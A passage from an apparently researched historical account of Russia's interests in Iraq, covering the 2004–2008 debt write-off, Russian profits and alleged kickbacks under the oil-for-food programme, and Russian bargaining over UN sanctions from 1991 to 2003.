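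When it joined the Paris Club in 1997, Russia also promised not to collect "pariah debt" while the other members were not doing so, according to *Russia to Join Paris Club of Creditor Nations*, a US government fact sheet published by USINFO that June. The fact sheet does not name the pariah countries, but Iraq, then under a UN embargo, was an obvious candidate. Even without the embargo, Russia could not easily have made a private deal with Saddam Hussein and stayed in good standing with the club.

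Repayment therefore required an end to the sanctions, but it also required that Iraq have money left after compensation and reconstruction, that the government in Baghdad accept Saddam Hussein's debts, and that other creditors not demand a larger share.

### Resolution 1483 and the first offers

In April 2003, as US-led forces were taking control of Iraq, the US deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, called on Russia to forgive Iraq's debt, although American officials had given assurances about it before the war. President Vladimir Putin told Reuters and other reporters that the proposal was "understandable and legitimate". But *Russia may agree to restructure Iraq's debt* (Seward, 2003) reported that by the end of the month Kudrin was ruling out a complete write-off and insisting that the Paris Club handle the matter. In June, Kudrin added that Iraq was not one of the world's poorest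 countries, according to Pravda's *Russia to defend its interests as regards Iraqi debts* (2003).

The Paris Club's standard terms allowed cancellation only for the poorest countries and gave others more time to pay, though the club had made exceptions for Poland and Egypt in 1991. Iraq had some of the largest oil reserves in the world, so under the standard terms Russia could expect to recover most of its money eventually.

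The Security Council had meanwhile weakened every creditor's position. Resolution 1483, which lifted the sanctions on 22 May 2003, directed Iraq's oil revenue into a new Development Fund for Iraq and protected both the revenue and the oil from seizure by creditors. Iraq still owed the money, but creditors could not enforce the debt against its main asset. The resolution also called for the debt to be restructured. Hinrichsen found little evidence that anyone fought over the protection clause, and no permanent member vetoed the resolution.

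Governments rarely sue each other over loans, so the clause protecting Iraq's assets hurt banks and suppliers more than government creditors. It still hurt Russia, because a debtor whose assets are safe can refuse a bad offer and wait. The United States had its own reason to want this protection, since the administration could hardly ask Congress for billions to rebuild Iraq and then let Iraq's earnings go to Russia, China or Saudi Arabia.

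President Bush appointed James Baker, a former secretary of state, to persuade Iraq's creditors to forgive most of what it owed. Baker met Putin on 18 December 2003. According to *Russia / Baker* (Gasperini, 2003), Putin agreed to discuss relief within the Paris Club but said that Russia "would be guided by its national interests".

Four days later Putin received a delegation from the Iraqi Governing Council, a body of Iraqi politicians that worked under the occupation. The delegates said afterwards that Russia would write off 65 per cent of the debt. In Dawn's *Russia to write off 65pc of debt*, Jalal Talabani, one of the delegates, says that Russia would consider cancelling the rest if it got "beneficial treatment in terms of oil contracts". Reuters' *Russia to Reduce Iraq Debt After Meeting with Iraqi Interim Government* (2003) reports that the offer depended on the Paris Club's approval.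 The offer came soon after Washington had reserved American-funded reconstruction contracts for companies from countries that had joined the war, which Russia had opposed.

### The argument for owing nothing

Some American officials wanted Iraq to go further and declare the debt "odious". Under this doctrine, a new government need not repay what a dictator borrowed if the people did not consent, the money did not benefit them and the lender knew this. John Snow, the US treasury secretary, publicly raised the idea. Soviet arms credits to Saddam Hussein fit this definition closely, and Russia would have received nothing if Iraq had made the argument successfully.

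Iraq's lawyers advised against repudiating the debt as odious. No court or treaty had established the odious debt doctrine, and Iraq would have had to show which of its thousands of loans were odious and which had paid for food or power stations. Lee Buchheit, who led the legal team, also expected most Paris Club members to walk out, since many of them sold goods and arms to dictators on credit. The US Treasury and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) preferred an ordinary negotiation, which by then looked likely to produce large cuts anyway. Abdalhudee adds that a new government did not want a reputation for refusing to pay.

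The doctrine may still have helped Iraq as a threat. In *The Iraq sovereign debt restructuring*, a later version of the same research, Hinrichsen suggests that creditors accepted bigger losses partly to keep the doctrine out of international law. If this concern influenced Russia, it did so late, because Russia was still holding out for a smaller debt cut in the last days of the talks.

### The Paris Club agreement of November 2004

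In 2003, before it dealt with Iraq, the Paris Club adopted the Evian approach, which made debt cancellation a regular option for countries that were not poor if the IMF judged that they could not carry their debts. The result for Iraq depended heavily on the oil price. The IMF assumed that Iraq would sell its oil at about $26 a barrel indefinitely, when the market price was already $46. European negotiators considered the forecast a fiction, and the IMF's own evaluation office later acknowledged that there had been political pressure to make Iraq look less able to pay.

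The United States and Britain first asked for a 95 per cent cut, while Russia and the European creditors offered 50 per cent. The American delegation and the club's chairman had already agreed privately that 80 per cent was realistic, and Germany's support moved the talks towards that figure. Russia was the last creditor to agree, after Bush had raised the matter with Putin in three meetings around a summit in Chile. Iraq then held out for total cancellation before signing on 21 November 2004, a few hours after the deadline.

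The Paris Club (2004) press release puts Iraq's debt to its members at $38.9 billion and sets out the cut in three steps:

- The creditors cancelled 30 per cent at once, or $11.6 billion, all of it late interest.
- They would cancel another 30 per cent when the IMF approved a standard lending programme for Iraq, which it did in December 2005.
- They would cancel a final 20 per cent after Iraq had completed three years of such programmes. They did so in December 2008.

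That left $7.8 billion, which Iraq would repay over 23 years, with no principal due for the first six. Iraq also promised not to give any other creditor a better deal. The stages kept Iraq under IMF supervision and let governments spread the loss over several budgets.

Paris Club members agree on terms and recommend them to their governments, and each government then cancels debt through its own agreement with the debtor. Russia took more than three years to sign its agreement with Iraq. Before it signed, the governor of Iraq's central bank, Sinan Al-Shibibi, said that "only Russia held out" on finalising the terms. GlobalMarkets' *Iraq edges closer to Arab, Russian debt deals* explains that Moscow also wanted Iraq to honour Saddam-era agreements, above all the oil and gas deals.

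Kudrin and the Iraqi foreign minister, Hoshyar Zebari, finally signed the debt agreement on 11 February 2008. Russia would forgive $12 billion of the $12.9 billion in stages, and Iraq would repay the remaining $900 million over 17 years. The 17-year term probably comes from the Paris Club's schedule of 23 years, which included a six-year grace period before repayments began.

### Why Russia gave up 93 per cent

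Russia gave up more than the Paris Club's 80 per cent because it had already promised to reduce its Soviet-era claims when it joined in 1997. Interfax's *Russia writes off over 92% of Iraqi debt* (2004) quotes Putin as saying that Russia had agreed on joining to write off up to 60 per cent of such debts and was now writing off 80 per cent "of the balance". A 60 per cent discount leaves 40 cents of each dollar, and the 80 per cent cut leaves a fifth of that, or 8 cents.

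The discount had several causes. The existing members had been forgiving poor countries' debts for years while Russia, outside the club, had forgiven nothing. Nobody knew what a Soviet rouble loan was worth in dollars. And the Soviet Union had been the only arms supplier to some of its debtors, which made the prices hard to defend. Storchak gives the outcome as four discount rates for four groups of countries: 35, 65, 70 and 80 per cent. It does not say which rate applied to Iraq, but the 2008 figures make it fairly clear:

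| Discount on joining | Total cut after the club's 80% | What Iraq would still owe of $12.9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 87% | $1.68 billion |
| 65% | 93% | $0.90 billion |
| 70% | 94% | $0.77 billion |
| 80% | 96% | $0.52 billion |

Only the 65 per cent rate produces both the 93 per cent and the $900 million. It also fits Storchak's statement that the highest rate was for countries that had bought their arms only from the Soviet Union, since Iraq had also bought heavily from France.

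In December 2003 Putin promised the Governing Council a 65 per cent write-off in the hope of oil contracts, but he may have been offering only what Russia had conceded to the Paris Club six years earlier. The delegates said that $3.5 billion would remain, which is 35 per cent of $10 billion. Dawn's report takes the $3.5 billion to be the original Soviet-era debt without interest, and the Paris Club's figure for principal, $3.45 billion, supports that reading. These figures are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

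Russia had accepted the 1997 terms because its claims were earning so little. Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Joins Paris Club* (1997) reports that the first deputy prime minister, Anatoly Chubais, expected membership to raise repayments from all debtors from $150–200 million a year to $500–700 million. He was too optimistic, at least at first. Storchak counts a little over $1.5 billion in Russia's first nine years as a member. Still, Russia was better off accepting smaller claims that the other creditors recognised, because debtors had ignored the larger ones.

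### Whether Russia traded the debt for oil

Several news organisations described the 2008 agreement as an exchange. *Russia exchanges debt for Iraqi oil* (2008), from the American radio programme Marketplace, called it a quid pro quo in which Iraq would revive its old contracts with Russian companies. A BBC report, preserved by News Sniffer as *Russia writes off its Iraqi debt*, said that "in return" Russian companies would gain access to invest up to $4 billion.

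Russia had tried to trade debt relief for protection of its economic interests in Iraq. Talabani described the offer in 2003, and a Kremlin source told Interfax at the time that the size of the write-off would depend on how Iraq treated those interests. According to an earlier Congressional Research Service report, Russia was willing to forgive over $4 billion if its companies could restart their Saddam-era contracts. In December 2004, after the Paris Club deal, Putin said he believed that Iraq's leaders would take the interests of Russian companies into account. *Russia writes off Iraq debt for possible oil stake* (Ridolfo, 2004) also cites a report in the newspaper Kommersant that Russian officials saw the debt and the oil as inextricably linked.

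Iraqi politicians encouraged these hopes without committing themselves. The interim prime minister, Iyad Allawi, promised Russia a "leading role" in reconstruction, but he was about to face an election, and Ridolfo noted that the next government would have no obligation to favor Russia. Abdul Aziz al-Hakim, who led the 2003 delegation, called West Qurna a technical question for the energy ministers. Al-Shibibi told his audience more bluntly that "debt is different from oil".

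By 2008 Russia seems to have given up on formally linking debt relief to oil access. The Financial Express' *Russia to agree remaining Iraqi debt write-off* (2008), a Reuters story from the day of the signing, reported that Russia was expected to write off the debt without reviving its earlier demand for preferential access to oil fields. Kudrin said Russian businesses, such as Lukoil, were ready to invest about $4 billion, but this offer did not guarantee them contracts. Iraq's oil minister had warned in 2007 that Lukoil would get no special favours, and in 2009 the company had to bid at auction.

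Russia also had little left to offer. It had accepted a 65 per cent debt reduction in principle in 1997 and the Paris Club's 80 per cent in 2004. It could now only withhold its signature, and delay put little pressure on Iraq, which was not paying anyway. The delay did make it harder for Iraq to persuade other governments to accept the same terms, because Russia was such a large creditor, but not enough to justify giving up one of the largest oil fields in the world.

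Besides the oil contracts, Russia's own debt gave it a reason to join the Paris Club consensus. In mid-2004 it owed the club's members $40.9 billion, about four times what Iraq owed Russia. Kudrin said openly that he expected "mutual understanding" on that debt after Russia had supported the Iraqi deal. In May 2005 the club agreed to let Russia repay $15 billion early, which saved it interest. No published evidence shows that the creditors gave these terms in return for Russia's support over Iraq, but an easier relationship with them was worth more to the Russian budget than recovering a few more cents per dollar of Iraqi debt.

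### What the settlement was worth

Russia recovered $900 million of its full $12.9 billion claim, or 7 cents on the dollar. The recovery was 26 cents on the dollar measured against the $3.45 billion in principal, and 18 cents measured against the $5 billion reported for 1990.

Those last two figures are not adjusted for the almost two decades of waiting. At 6 per cent interest, $900 million in early 2008 was worth about $330 million at the end of 1990, or less than 7 cents for each dollar that Iraq owed then.

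The figure of 7 cents holds only if Iraq pays a normal rate of interest on the remaining balance. Hinrichsen gives 6 per cent as the rate in the Paris Club agreement. If Russia's deal carried the same rate, a lender who discounted future money at 6 per cent would have valued the balance at about $900 million on the day of signing. If the balance carried no interest and Iraq repaid it on the club's schedule, the same lender would have valued it at only about $475 million, or less than 4 cents on the dollar.

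Paris Club members that applied the standard terms kept 20 cents on the dollar, and so did Russia, measured against its claim after the 1997 discount. Iraq offered commercial creditors 10.25 cents. The United States forgave its entire $4.1 billion in December 2004, but the Treasury had valued that claim at $360 million, or about 9 cents on the dollar. At the same valuation, the $8.9 billion that Russia was claiming at the start of 2004 would have been worth around $780 million, so the 2008 settlement was close to the debt's realistic value.

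Spread evenly over 17 years, $900 million comes to $53 million a year, about a third of what Lukoil would earn before tax from its share of the West Qurna-2 fee. The Paris Club's schedule runs from July 2011 to January 2028, with 34 half-yearly payments. If Iraq has kept to that schedule with Russia, it has repaid about nine tenths of the balance.

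## Russian profits from the oil-for-food programme

Unlike the debt and the West Qurna-2 contract, the oil-for-food programme paid Russians while the sanctions lasted. Russian companies contracted for about $19.3 billion of Iraqi oil, 30 per cent of the $64.2 billion that Iraq sold. French companies came second with $4.4 billion. These totals are from *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005), a report by the UN's Independent Inquiry Committee, which Paul Volcker led.

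Russian buyers paid the $19.3 billion into the UN account for the oil. Their profit came from reselling it for a few cents more per barrel, often to traders from countries that Iraq refused to supply directly.

### How an oil allocation worked

An oil allocation was the right to buy a set amount of Iraqi crude, usually between one and ten million barrels, during one of the programme's six-month phases. In the first phase Iraq sold to any company that could send a tanker. It began to favour friendly countries in mid-1997, and a year later a council of senior officials was choosing the recipients. Vice President Taha Yassin Ramadan dealt with Russia and China, Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz with France and Italy, and Saddam Hussein approved the final list. Iraq preferred companies from Russia, France and China because those countries were permanent members of the UN Security Council and wanted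 the sanctions lifted.

The Russian government helped to divide up Russia's share of the oil. At the start of each phase, its Ministry of Fuel and Energy sent Baghdad a list of companies and amounts. In March 1999 Iraq refused the oil company Tatneft extra oil because the ministry had not allocated it any for that phase. Russian officials later told the Independent Inquiry Committee that the ministry nominated companies but did not distribute oil among them, which is hard to reconcile with the reason Iraq gave Tatneft.

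The holder of an allocation did not need to know anything about oil, because the holder named a company to sign the contract with Iraq. That company resold the oil at a premium over the official price to a trader with tankers and customers. Traders paid the premium because the official price was usually a little below the market price.

Saddam Hussein's government lost very little by underpricing its oil, because the UN controlled the proceeds. If Iraq sold a barrel for 25 cents too little, it gave up money it could not freely spend, and its friends abroad kept the difference as profit.

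In the autumn of 2000 Iraq began to claim part of the premium by demanding a surcharge on every barrel, payable outside the UN account. The surcharge started at 10 cents. Iraq then tried to charge 50 cents, but buyers refused, so it settled for 25 cents on oil going to Europe and 30 cents on oil going to North America. It lowered the rate to 15 cents in 2002 and dropped the surcharge that autumn, after collecting $228.8 million.

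More than $52 million of this was cash that company representatives brought to the Iraqi embassy in Moscow. Embassy staff counted the money, wrote receipts and carried it to Baghdad in red canvas diplomatic bags, each of which could hold $1.5 million in hundred-dollar bills.

### One allocation in numbers

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Report on Oil Allocations Granted to the Russian Presidential Council* (2005) traces several allocations through the records of Bayoil, a Houston oil trader. Iraq called the Russian president's administration, headed by Alexander Voloshin, the "Presidential Council". Voloshin's friend Sergey Issakov, an airline executive, signed one of the contracts in Baghdad in January 2001 for Rosnefteimpex, a Russian trading company.

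Bayoil loaded about 6.27 million barrels under this contract between April and July 2001, in one shipment for Europe and three for North America. On top of the official price, it paid $2.14 million to Haverhill Trading, a company in Cyprus whose real owners are unknown. The subcommittee estimated that the $2.14 million was divided as follows:

- $1,773,457 went to Iraq as the surcharge.
- $125,434 went to the Russian purchasing company, at 2 cents a barrel.
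- $241,149 went to the allocation holder.

The surcharge figure is fairly reliable, because the Iraqi marketing company recorded the whole surcharge on the contract as paid. The holder's share is only the remainder after subtracting the other two amounts. The subcommittee called it "the logical conclusion" that this money reached Issakov for the benefit of the presidential administration, but cited no bank record of such a payment.

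The same method gives these estimates for four of the contracts, in US cents per barrel:

| When Bayoil loaded the oil | Total premium | To Iraq | To the purchasing company | To the allocation holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August–October 2000 | 24.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 22.0 |
| April–July 2001 | 34.1 | 28.3 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| August–November 2001 | 38.6 | 30.0 | 2.0 | 6.6 |
| October–December 2002 | 6.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

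If these estimates are right, the surcharge took most of the allocation holders' profit. Their profit did not recover when Iraq dropped the surcharge, because the United States and Britain were shrinking the premium in another way. Since late 2001 they had been delaying the sanctions committee's approval of prices until after the oil had shipped, so that Iraq could no longer fix a low price in advance. In August 2002 the Russian Foreign Ministry called for a special session of the committee to restore the old procedure. Restoring it would have widened the traders' margins, but it would also have helped Iraq export more, because uncertainty about prices was driving buyers away.

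Russians made roughly $120 million from the whole oil trade, or about $20 million a year, by an estimate based on the subcommittee's figures. Across five contracts covering 30.5 million barrels, the purchasing companies and allocation holders together kept about 12 cents a barrel. The estimate applies that margin to the billion or so barrels that Russian companies bought over the life of the programme, at an average price a little under $20.

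The estimate is extrapolated from one trader's dealings with one group of recipients, and a company with its own refineries or customers may have kept more. The oil trade still looks small next to West Qurna-2, which would have earned its foreign partners $219 million a year at a profit of $1 a barrel, although the traders were already receiving their money.

### Selling goods to Iraq

Russian companies also sold goods to Iraq, which bought $34.5 billion of food, medicine, equipment and other supplies from 3,614 companies worldwide. Here too Iraq favoured its friends and demanded secret payments. It began charging inflated transport fees in 1999 and added a general 10 per cent fee in 2000. Suppliers often raised their prices to cover the fee, so the kickback in effect came out of the UN account. Iraq collected more than $1.5 billion this way, nearly seven times as much as it made from the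 oil surcharge.

The Russian Engineering Company, which Issakov chaired, was one of the Russian suppliers. It sold Iraq more than $121 million of goods, about a third of one per cent of the total, and also bought Iraqi oil.

In September 2002, British intelligence estimated that Russia would earn $2.5 billion from oil-for-food contracts that year. The figure may include oil as well as goods. If it was mostly goods, even a 5 per cent profit would have been $125 million in one year, about as much as the oil margins may have produced over the entire programme. The contracts to sell goods to Iraq were therefore probably the more valuable part of Russia's trade.

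### The Russian recipients

Five of the largest Russian buyers together took more than 500 million barrels. The last column gives the surcharge payments recorded at the Moscow embassy:

| Company | Oil bought, million barrels | Cash surcharges at the embassy |
|---|---|---|
| Zarubezhneft, state-owned | 168.4 | $7.9 million |
| Alfa Eco, part of the private Alfa Group | 106.1 | $2.0 million |
| Lukoil and two subsidiaries | 93.4 | $1.1 million |
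| Machinoimport | 86.9 | $1.5 million |
| ACTEC, a company founded around 1995 | 71.9 | $5.8 million |

Companies bought some of this oil on behalf of politicians. According to Iraqi records, the Communist Party received allocations of 125.1 million barrels, the nationalist politician Vladimir Zhirinovsky 73 million and the Party of Peace and Unity 55.5 million. Iraq was buying influence, but it did not always choose the recipients carefully. The Communist leader, Gennady Zyuganov, had come second in two presidential elections, while the Party of Peace and Unity had never held a seat in the lower house of parliament.

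The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations counted another 90 million barrels for the presidential administration. It also named the Foreign Ministry as a recipient, and Iraqi documents it obtained mention extra oil for the Russian ambassador in Baghdad.

### How strong the evidence is

There is little doubt that Iraq used oil allocations to win support. *Regime Finance and Procurement*, a chapter of the Iraq Survey Group's 2004 report, found that Iraq used both legal and illegal trade to "buy influence and gain allies". The group was the US-led team under Charles Duelfer that searched for Iraq's weapons after the invasion. Ramadan told the Senate investigators that the allocations were "compensation for support".

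The Independent Inquiry Committee also had good evidence that the surcharges were paid. It obtained the Iraqi marketing company's payment database and checked it against bank records from Jordan and Lebanon. Former embassy staff confirmed their signatures on the Moscow receipts. But the committee could not find the Baghdad bank records that would have shown the embassy cash arriving.

It is less certain who paid the surcharges. The Russian companies that responded denied paying them, but only Lukoil seems to have offered a detailed defence. It had earned $112,255 by reselling one cargo contract to Bayoil at 3 cents a barrel, and it argued that it would not have paid a surcharge ten times as large. Its denial may well be true, because Iraq had allocated that oil to Zhirinovsky, and Iraqi officials said that his representative brought the surcharge money for his allocations to the embassy.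 The Independent Inquiry Committee also warned that a payment on a company's contract did not prove that the company had made it or known about it.

An allocation listed for a politician in an Iraqi file shows what Baghdad intended to give, not necessarily what the politician received. The Iraq Survey Group said it often could not confirm from documents or detainees that a deal had gone through or that a foreign official had agreed to it. It had neither the mandate nor the means to investigate the foreigners it named.

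The case against Zhirinovsky is stronger than most because the evidence includes bank transfers. In 1999 Bayoil sent $1,681,885 to a shell company, which forwarded all but $10 to an account in Cyprus "in favor of Igor Lebedev", the name of Zhirinovsky's son. In 2002 Zhirinovsky offered Iraq a building in Moscow to settle unpaid surcharges, and Russian property records confirm that Lebedev transferred one. Zhirinovsky said he never received a cent from Iraq.

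The case against Voloshin is much weaker. In May 2005 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations suspected that he had benefited from two oil allocations that the Russian company Impexoil used. Iraq had a written request for more oil for the company, in Voloshin's name and on what looked like Kremlin stationery. Voloshin called it a forgery. That October the Independent Inquiry Committee reported that the signature did not resemble his and that the committee had found no tie between him and Impexoil. Someone may have used his name to get oil. If so, the Senate estimates would change little, because $2.85 million of the $2.98 million in suspected payments came from Issakov's contracts.

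Much of the rest depends on interviews with former Iraqi officials, some in detention, who may have wanted to please their interrogators or shift blame. They also made mistakes. One official illustrated the scheme with a discount of $5 a barrel, while Bayoil's accounts show premiums of less than 50 cents. Aziz and Ramadan said that Unity, the party associated with President Putin, had received large allocations, but the UN inquiry's chapter on Russian parties covers only the unrelated Party of Peace and Unity. The similar names may have caused confusion.

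The officials' most serious claim was that Saddam Hussein told his subordinates to "show gratitude" with oil and import contracts after Russia threatened in the summer of 2000 to veto an American anti-smuggling proposal in the Security Council. Even if this is accurate, Iraq rewarded Russia after the threat, which Russia might have made anyway. The subcommittee acknowledged that connecting an allocation to a particular vote is "problematic". A former Iraqi official told the UN inquiry that recipients did not have to do a specific favour in return.

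### The British assessment of September 2002

In July 2001 *Iraq continuing erosion of sanctions* (2001), an assessment prepared for the British government by its Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), reported that Iraq wanted closer commercial ties with Russia and its neighbours to make it harder for the UN Security Council to pass an effective resolution.

The JIC returned to the subject on 3 September 2002 in an assessment called "Iraqi Trade: A Tool of Influence". The Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, late July to 14 September 2002*, part of Britain's official investigation of the war, summarises and quotes the assessment. The JIC judged that the existing arrangements gave Russia a "privileged commercial position", but that a government that replaced Saddam Hussein might not honour contracts that depended on the end of sanctions. It added that Iraqi bribes had helped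 to create a pro-Iraqi lobby in Russia, but that Russia was still the stronger partner. It thought Moscow's policy was "to hope for the best and plan for the worst".

The JIC's judgements about Iraqi weapons that month were badly wrong, but its account of the trade was more accurate. Later investigators confirmed both the oil surcharge and the 10 per cent fee on imports.

### Why the Russian stakes conflicted

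The assessment describes two kinds of stake that called for different policies. The oil-for-food trade was income under sanctions, profit that exists only while sanctions last. The field contract and the debt were claims payable after sanctions:

| Outcome | Oil-for-food trade | West Qurna-2 | Soviet-era debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Council loosens the sanctions but keeps them | Grows | Stays frozen | Stays unpaid |
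| The Council lifts them with Saddam Hussein in power | Ends | Can go ahead | Iraq may legally pay |
| The sanctions end after his overthrow | Ends | New government may cancel it | New government may dispute it |

Fully lifting the sanctions would have ended the special trade, because Iraq would have received its oil money directly. Every discount to a Russian middleman would then have come out of the government's own income. Iraq could also have bought goods from anyone without asking the sanctions committee, and it might well have preferred Western suppliers. Even under the programme, Iraq favoured Russia partly as a second choice. According to Ramadan, Iraq at first gave oil to American companies in the hope of softening US policy, and passed their share to the Russians when that failed.

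When the Council removed the limit on oil sales in 1999, Iraq had more contracts to hand out, and the JIC thought this had "significantly" increased Iraq's power of patronage. If Russia had cared only about this trade, it would therefore have wanted fewer restrictions on Iraqi sales and purchases, but not the end of the UN programme.

The companies that depended most on the programme were traders such as Alfa Eco, Rosnefteimpex and ACTEC, which seems to have been founded to do business under it. The political parties and Issakov were in a similar position. Officials at the Ministry of Fuel and Energy also stood to lose influence, because they helped decide which companies got oil.

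Lukoil had far more to gain from the lifting of sanctions than from the oil-for-food trade. It would have earned about $2.8 million on all its Iraqi oil purchases at the 3 cents a barrel it reported on the Zhirinovsky contract. The Finance Ministry wanted the Soviet-era debt repaid and had no comparable reason to value the oil trade. The foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, told the UN in August 2000 that the sanctions had cost Russia more than $22.7 billion, though his ministry was promoting Russian companies in Baghdad at the same time.

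Zarubezhneft and Machinoimport had an interest in the programme as large buyers of Iraqi oil, and in the lifting of sanctions as partners in West Qurna-2. Even Issakov's airline hoped to sell passenger jets to Iraq once the sanctions ended.

The public statements of Russians who received Iraqi oil allocations are a poor guide to which outcome they preferred. Zyuganov and Zhirinovsky both called for an end to the sanctions, and Iraq gave them oil partly for that reason, but lifting the sanctions would have made their allocations worthless. They could safely campaign against the sanctions as long as the United States and Britain were certain to refuse to lift them.

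Russia could gain from one kind of stake while losing the other, since Iraq could punish one Russian company and reward another. In 2001 Iraq threatened to withdraw contracts from Russian firms altogether. In December 2002 it cancelled Lukoil's contract for West Qurna-2 but signed a new oil sale with Impexoil.

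## Russian diplomacy and bargaining over the sanctions, 1991 to 2003

Russia never vetoed a Security Council resolution on Iraq. Between 1992 and 2002 it abstained five times, once each in September and October 1997, twice in December 1999 and once on 30 December 2002. In 2001 it stopped the American "smart sanctions" plan by threatening a veto, and the draft never came to a vote.

| Date | Proposal | What Russia did | Threat or offer on the table |
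|---|---|---|---|
| October 1994 | Resolution 949, telling Iraq to pull its troops back from Kuwait's border | Voted for it and mediated in Baghdad | American forces on their way to the Gulf; Iraq ready to recognise Kuwait |
| 23 October 1997 | Resolution 1134, threatening Iraqi officials with a travel ban | Abstained | American pressure for an immediate ban |
| 12 November 1997 | Resolution 1137, imposing the travel ban | Voted for it | Iraqi order expelling American inspectors; possible American air strikes |
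| 17 December 1999 | Resolution 1284, creating a new inspection body | Abstained | Suspension of sanctions if Iraq cooperated; no limit on oil sales |
| 1 June 2001 | Resolution 1352, allowing a month to negotiate smart sanctions | Resisted, then voted for it | American release of $703.5 million in held contracts, many of them Russian |
| June–July 2001 | British draft on smart sanctions | Threatened a veto | Iraqi threat to cut off Russian contracts |
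| 29 November 2001 | Resolution 1382, setting a deadline of 30 May 2002 for a new goods list | Voted for it | Six more months of oil-for-food trade and talks |
| 14 May 2002 | Resolution 1409, adopting the goods list | Co-sponsored it and voted for it | American release of Russian contracts; Iraqi warning that Russia would suffer |
| 8 November 2002 | Resolution 1441, giving Iraq a last chance to disarm | Voted for it | American threat of war; talk of protecting Russian interests |
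| March 2003 | British, American and Spanish draft clearing the way for war | Said it would block the draft | American readiness to invade without the Council |
| 22 May 2003 | Resolution 1483, lifting the sanctions | Voted for it | Six months to wind up the oil-for-food programme |

### From supporting the embargo to asking for relief

The Soviet Union voted for the embargo in 1990 and for the ceasefire terms in 1991, and Russia kept to that policy at first. Boris Yeltsin's government wanted Western loans and good relations with Washington. In 1992 it sent two naval ships to the Gulf to help enforce the sanctions.

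By January 1994 Yeltsin was asking for sanctions relief. The Clinton Library's *President's Dinner with President Yeltsin* (1994), a declassified American cable, mentions Russian interest in "opening up the sanctions regime" so that Iraq would repay part of its debt. Clinton replied that Russia would suffer from falling oil prices if Iraq could sell its oil, according to the National Security Archive's *The Clinton-Yeltsin Moscow Summit, January 1994*. His objection was reasonable, because Russia was exporting about 2.5 million barrels of crude a day. A fall of $1 a barrel would have cost it around $900 million a year, probably more than Iraq could have repaid annually.

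That October Iraq moved troops towards Kuwait, and the United States sent forces to the Gulf. Yeltsin's foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, flew to Baghdad and met Saddam Hussein on 13 October. In the United Nations' *Joint Communiqué on the Outcome of the Meeting in Baghdad* (1994), Russia supported lifting the sanctions. Under Kozyrev's plan, Iraq would recognise Kuwait and its border, and long-term weapons monitoring would then begin with a trial period of no more than six months. After that, the Council would decide on lifting the oil ban without adding new conditions.

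In a telephone call recorded by the Clinton Library, Clinton had already told Yeltsin it was fine for Kozyrev to "talk some sense into Saddam", but had refused to relax the sanctions in return for a troop withdrawal. Yeltsin answered that the two questions were separate. Russia then voted with the rest of the Council for Resolution 949, which ordered the troops back. Two days later, Kozyrev attended the *Security Council 3439th meeting* (1994) to argue for his timetable, but the Council did not adopt it. Iraq recognised Kuwait in November but got no sanctions relief in return.

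Iraq gave Russia reasons to keep seeking an end to the sanctions. In February 1996 a Russian official said the two countries had concluded about $10 billion of deals that would start once the sanctions ended, the Jamestown Foundation reported. Most of the deals were in energy, but others covered a steel plant and chemical factories. The official added that Iraq had promised to repay its $7 billion debt as soon as the sanctions ended. Iraq risked little by making such promises, since it would not have to keep them until the United States and Britain agreed to lift the embargo.

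### The inspectors' return in November 1997

Yevgeny Primakov, who succeeded Kozyrev in January 1996, was a Middle East specialist who had known Saddam Hussein for decades. His best chance to mediate came in the autumn of 1997, half a year after Lukoil signed its contract for West Qurna-2.

In October 1997 the Security Council threatened to ban some Iraqi officials from travelling if Iraq kept obstructing weapons inspectors, with Russia abstaining. The Clinton administration noted in the Public Papers of the Presidents (1997) that no Council member had questioned the need to continue the sanctions, only when and how to add to them. Iraq responded to the threat by ordering the American inspectors out, and Russia then joined a unanimous vote to impose the travel ban.

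On 16 November Clinton asked Yeltsin to help get the inspectors back in. Yeltsin promised to write to Saddam Hussein within hours, according to the White House's *Telephone Conversation with Russian President Yeltsin* (1997), a declassified memorandum. He said that in return Russia wanted the Council to deal with "one problem at a time", closing the nuclear file before moving on to the next.

Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, travelled to Moscow and reached a bargain with Primakov. Iraq would readmit all the inspectors, including the Americans, and Russia would work for an early end to the sanctions, above all the ban on oil exports. The foreign ministers of the permanent members met in Geneva on 20 November to discuss the arrangement, and the inspectors returned the next day. Sandy Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, was cautious, saying that "the proof of that will be in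 its actions" (*Berger Briefing on Iraq/Geneva Talks November 20*, 1997).

Yeltsin tried to keep Russia's side of the bargain in another call with Clinton on 22 November. He proposed that they agree on which disarmament issues Iraq had settled and then "lift some part of the embargo". Later in the call he asked for "just a small concession" in the Security Council. According to the White House memorandum, Clinton said inspectors should decide whether Iraq had complied, and he described at length the chemical and biological weapons still missing from Iraq's records. He offered to expand the oil-for-food programme if Iraq cooperated.

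In February 1998 the UN Security Council raised the limit on Iraqi oil sales, which helped Russian traders but did not advance Lukoil's contract or the repayment of Iraq's Soviet-era debt.

Russia came close to getting the file on Iraq's nuclear weapons closed in the summer of 1998. Jeremy Greenstock, Britain's ambassador to the UN from 1998 to 2003, describes this in *Developments at the UN*, his written statement to Britain's inquiry into the Iraq war. He says the Security Council almost agreed in July and August that Iraq was no longer pursuing nuclear weapons. The United States blocked the finding because Iraq had not met every detailed requirement. Greenstock's account suggests that Primakov's bargain failed because Russia had promised something only the United States could give. Iraq also helped ruin the bargain by obstructing the inspectors again.

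### Parliament, the bombing and Resolution 1284

Members of the Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, wanted a harder line. During another dispute over inspections in February 1998, they drafted a resolution calling on Russia to ignore the sanctions if anyone attacked Iraq. The milder version they adopted on 4 February asked Yeltsin to have the Foreign Ministry study whether Russia should keep observing the sanctions if someone used force without the Security Council's approval, the Jamestown Foundation reported.

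That December the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days without seeking such approval, after the chief inspector, Richard Butler, reported that Iraqi obstruction had made his work impossible. Russia recalled its ambassadors from Washington and London but did not withdraw from the embargo. According to Greenstock, nobody formally proposed that the Council condemn the bombing. The United States and Britain could have vetoed such a motion.

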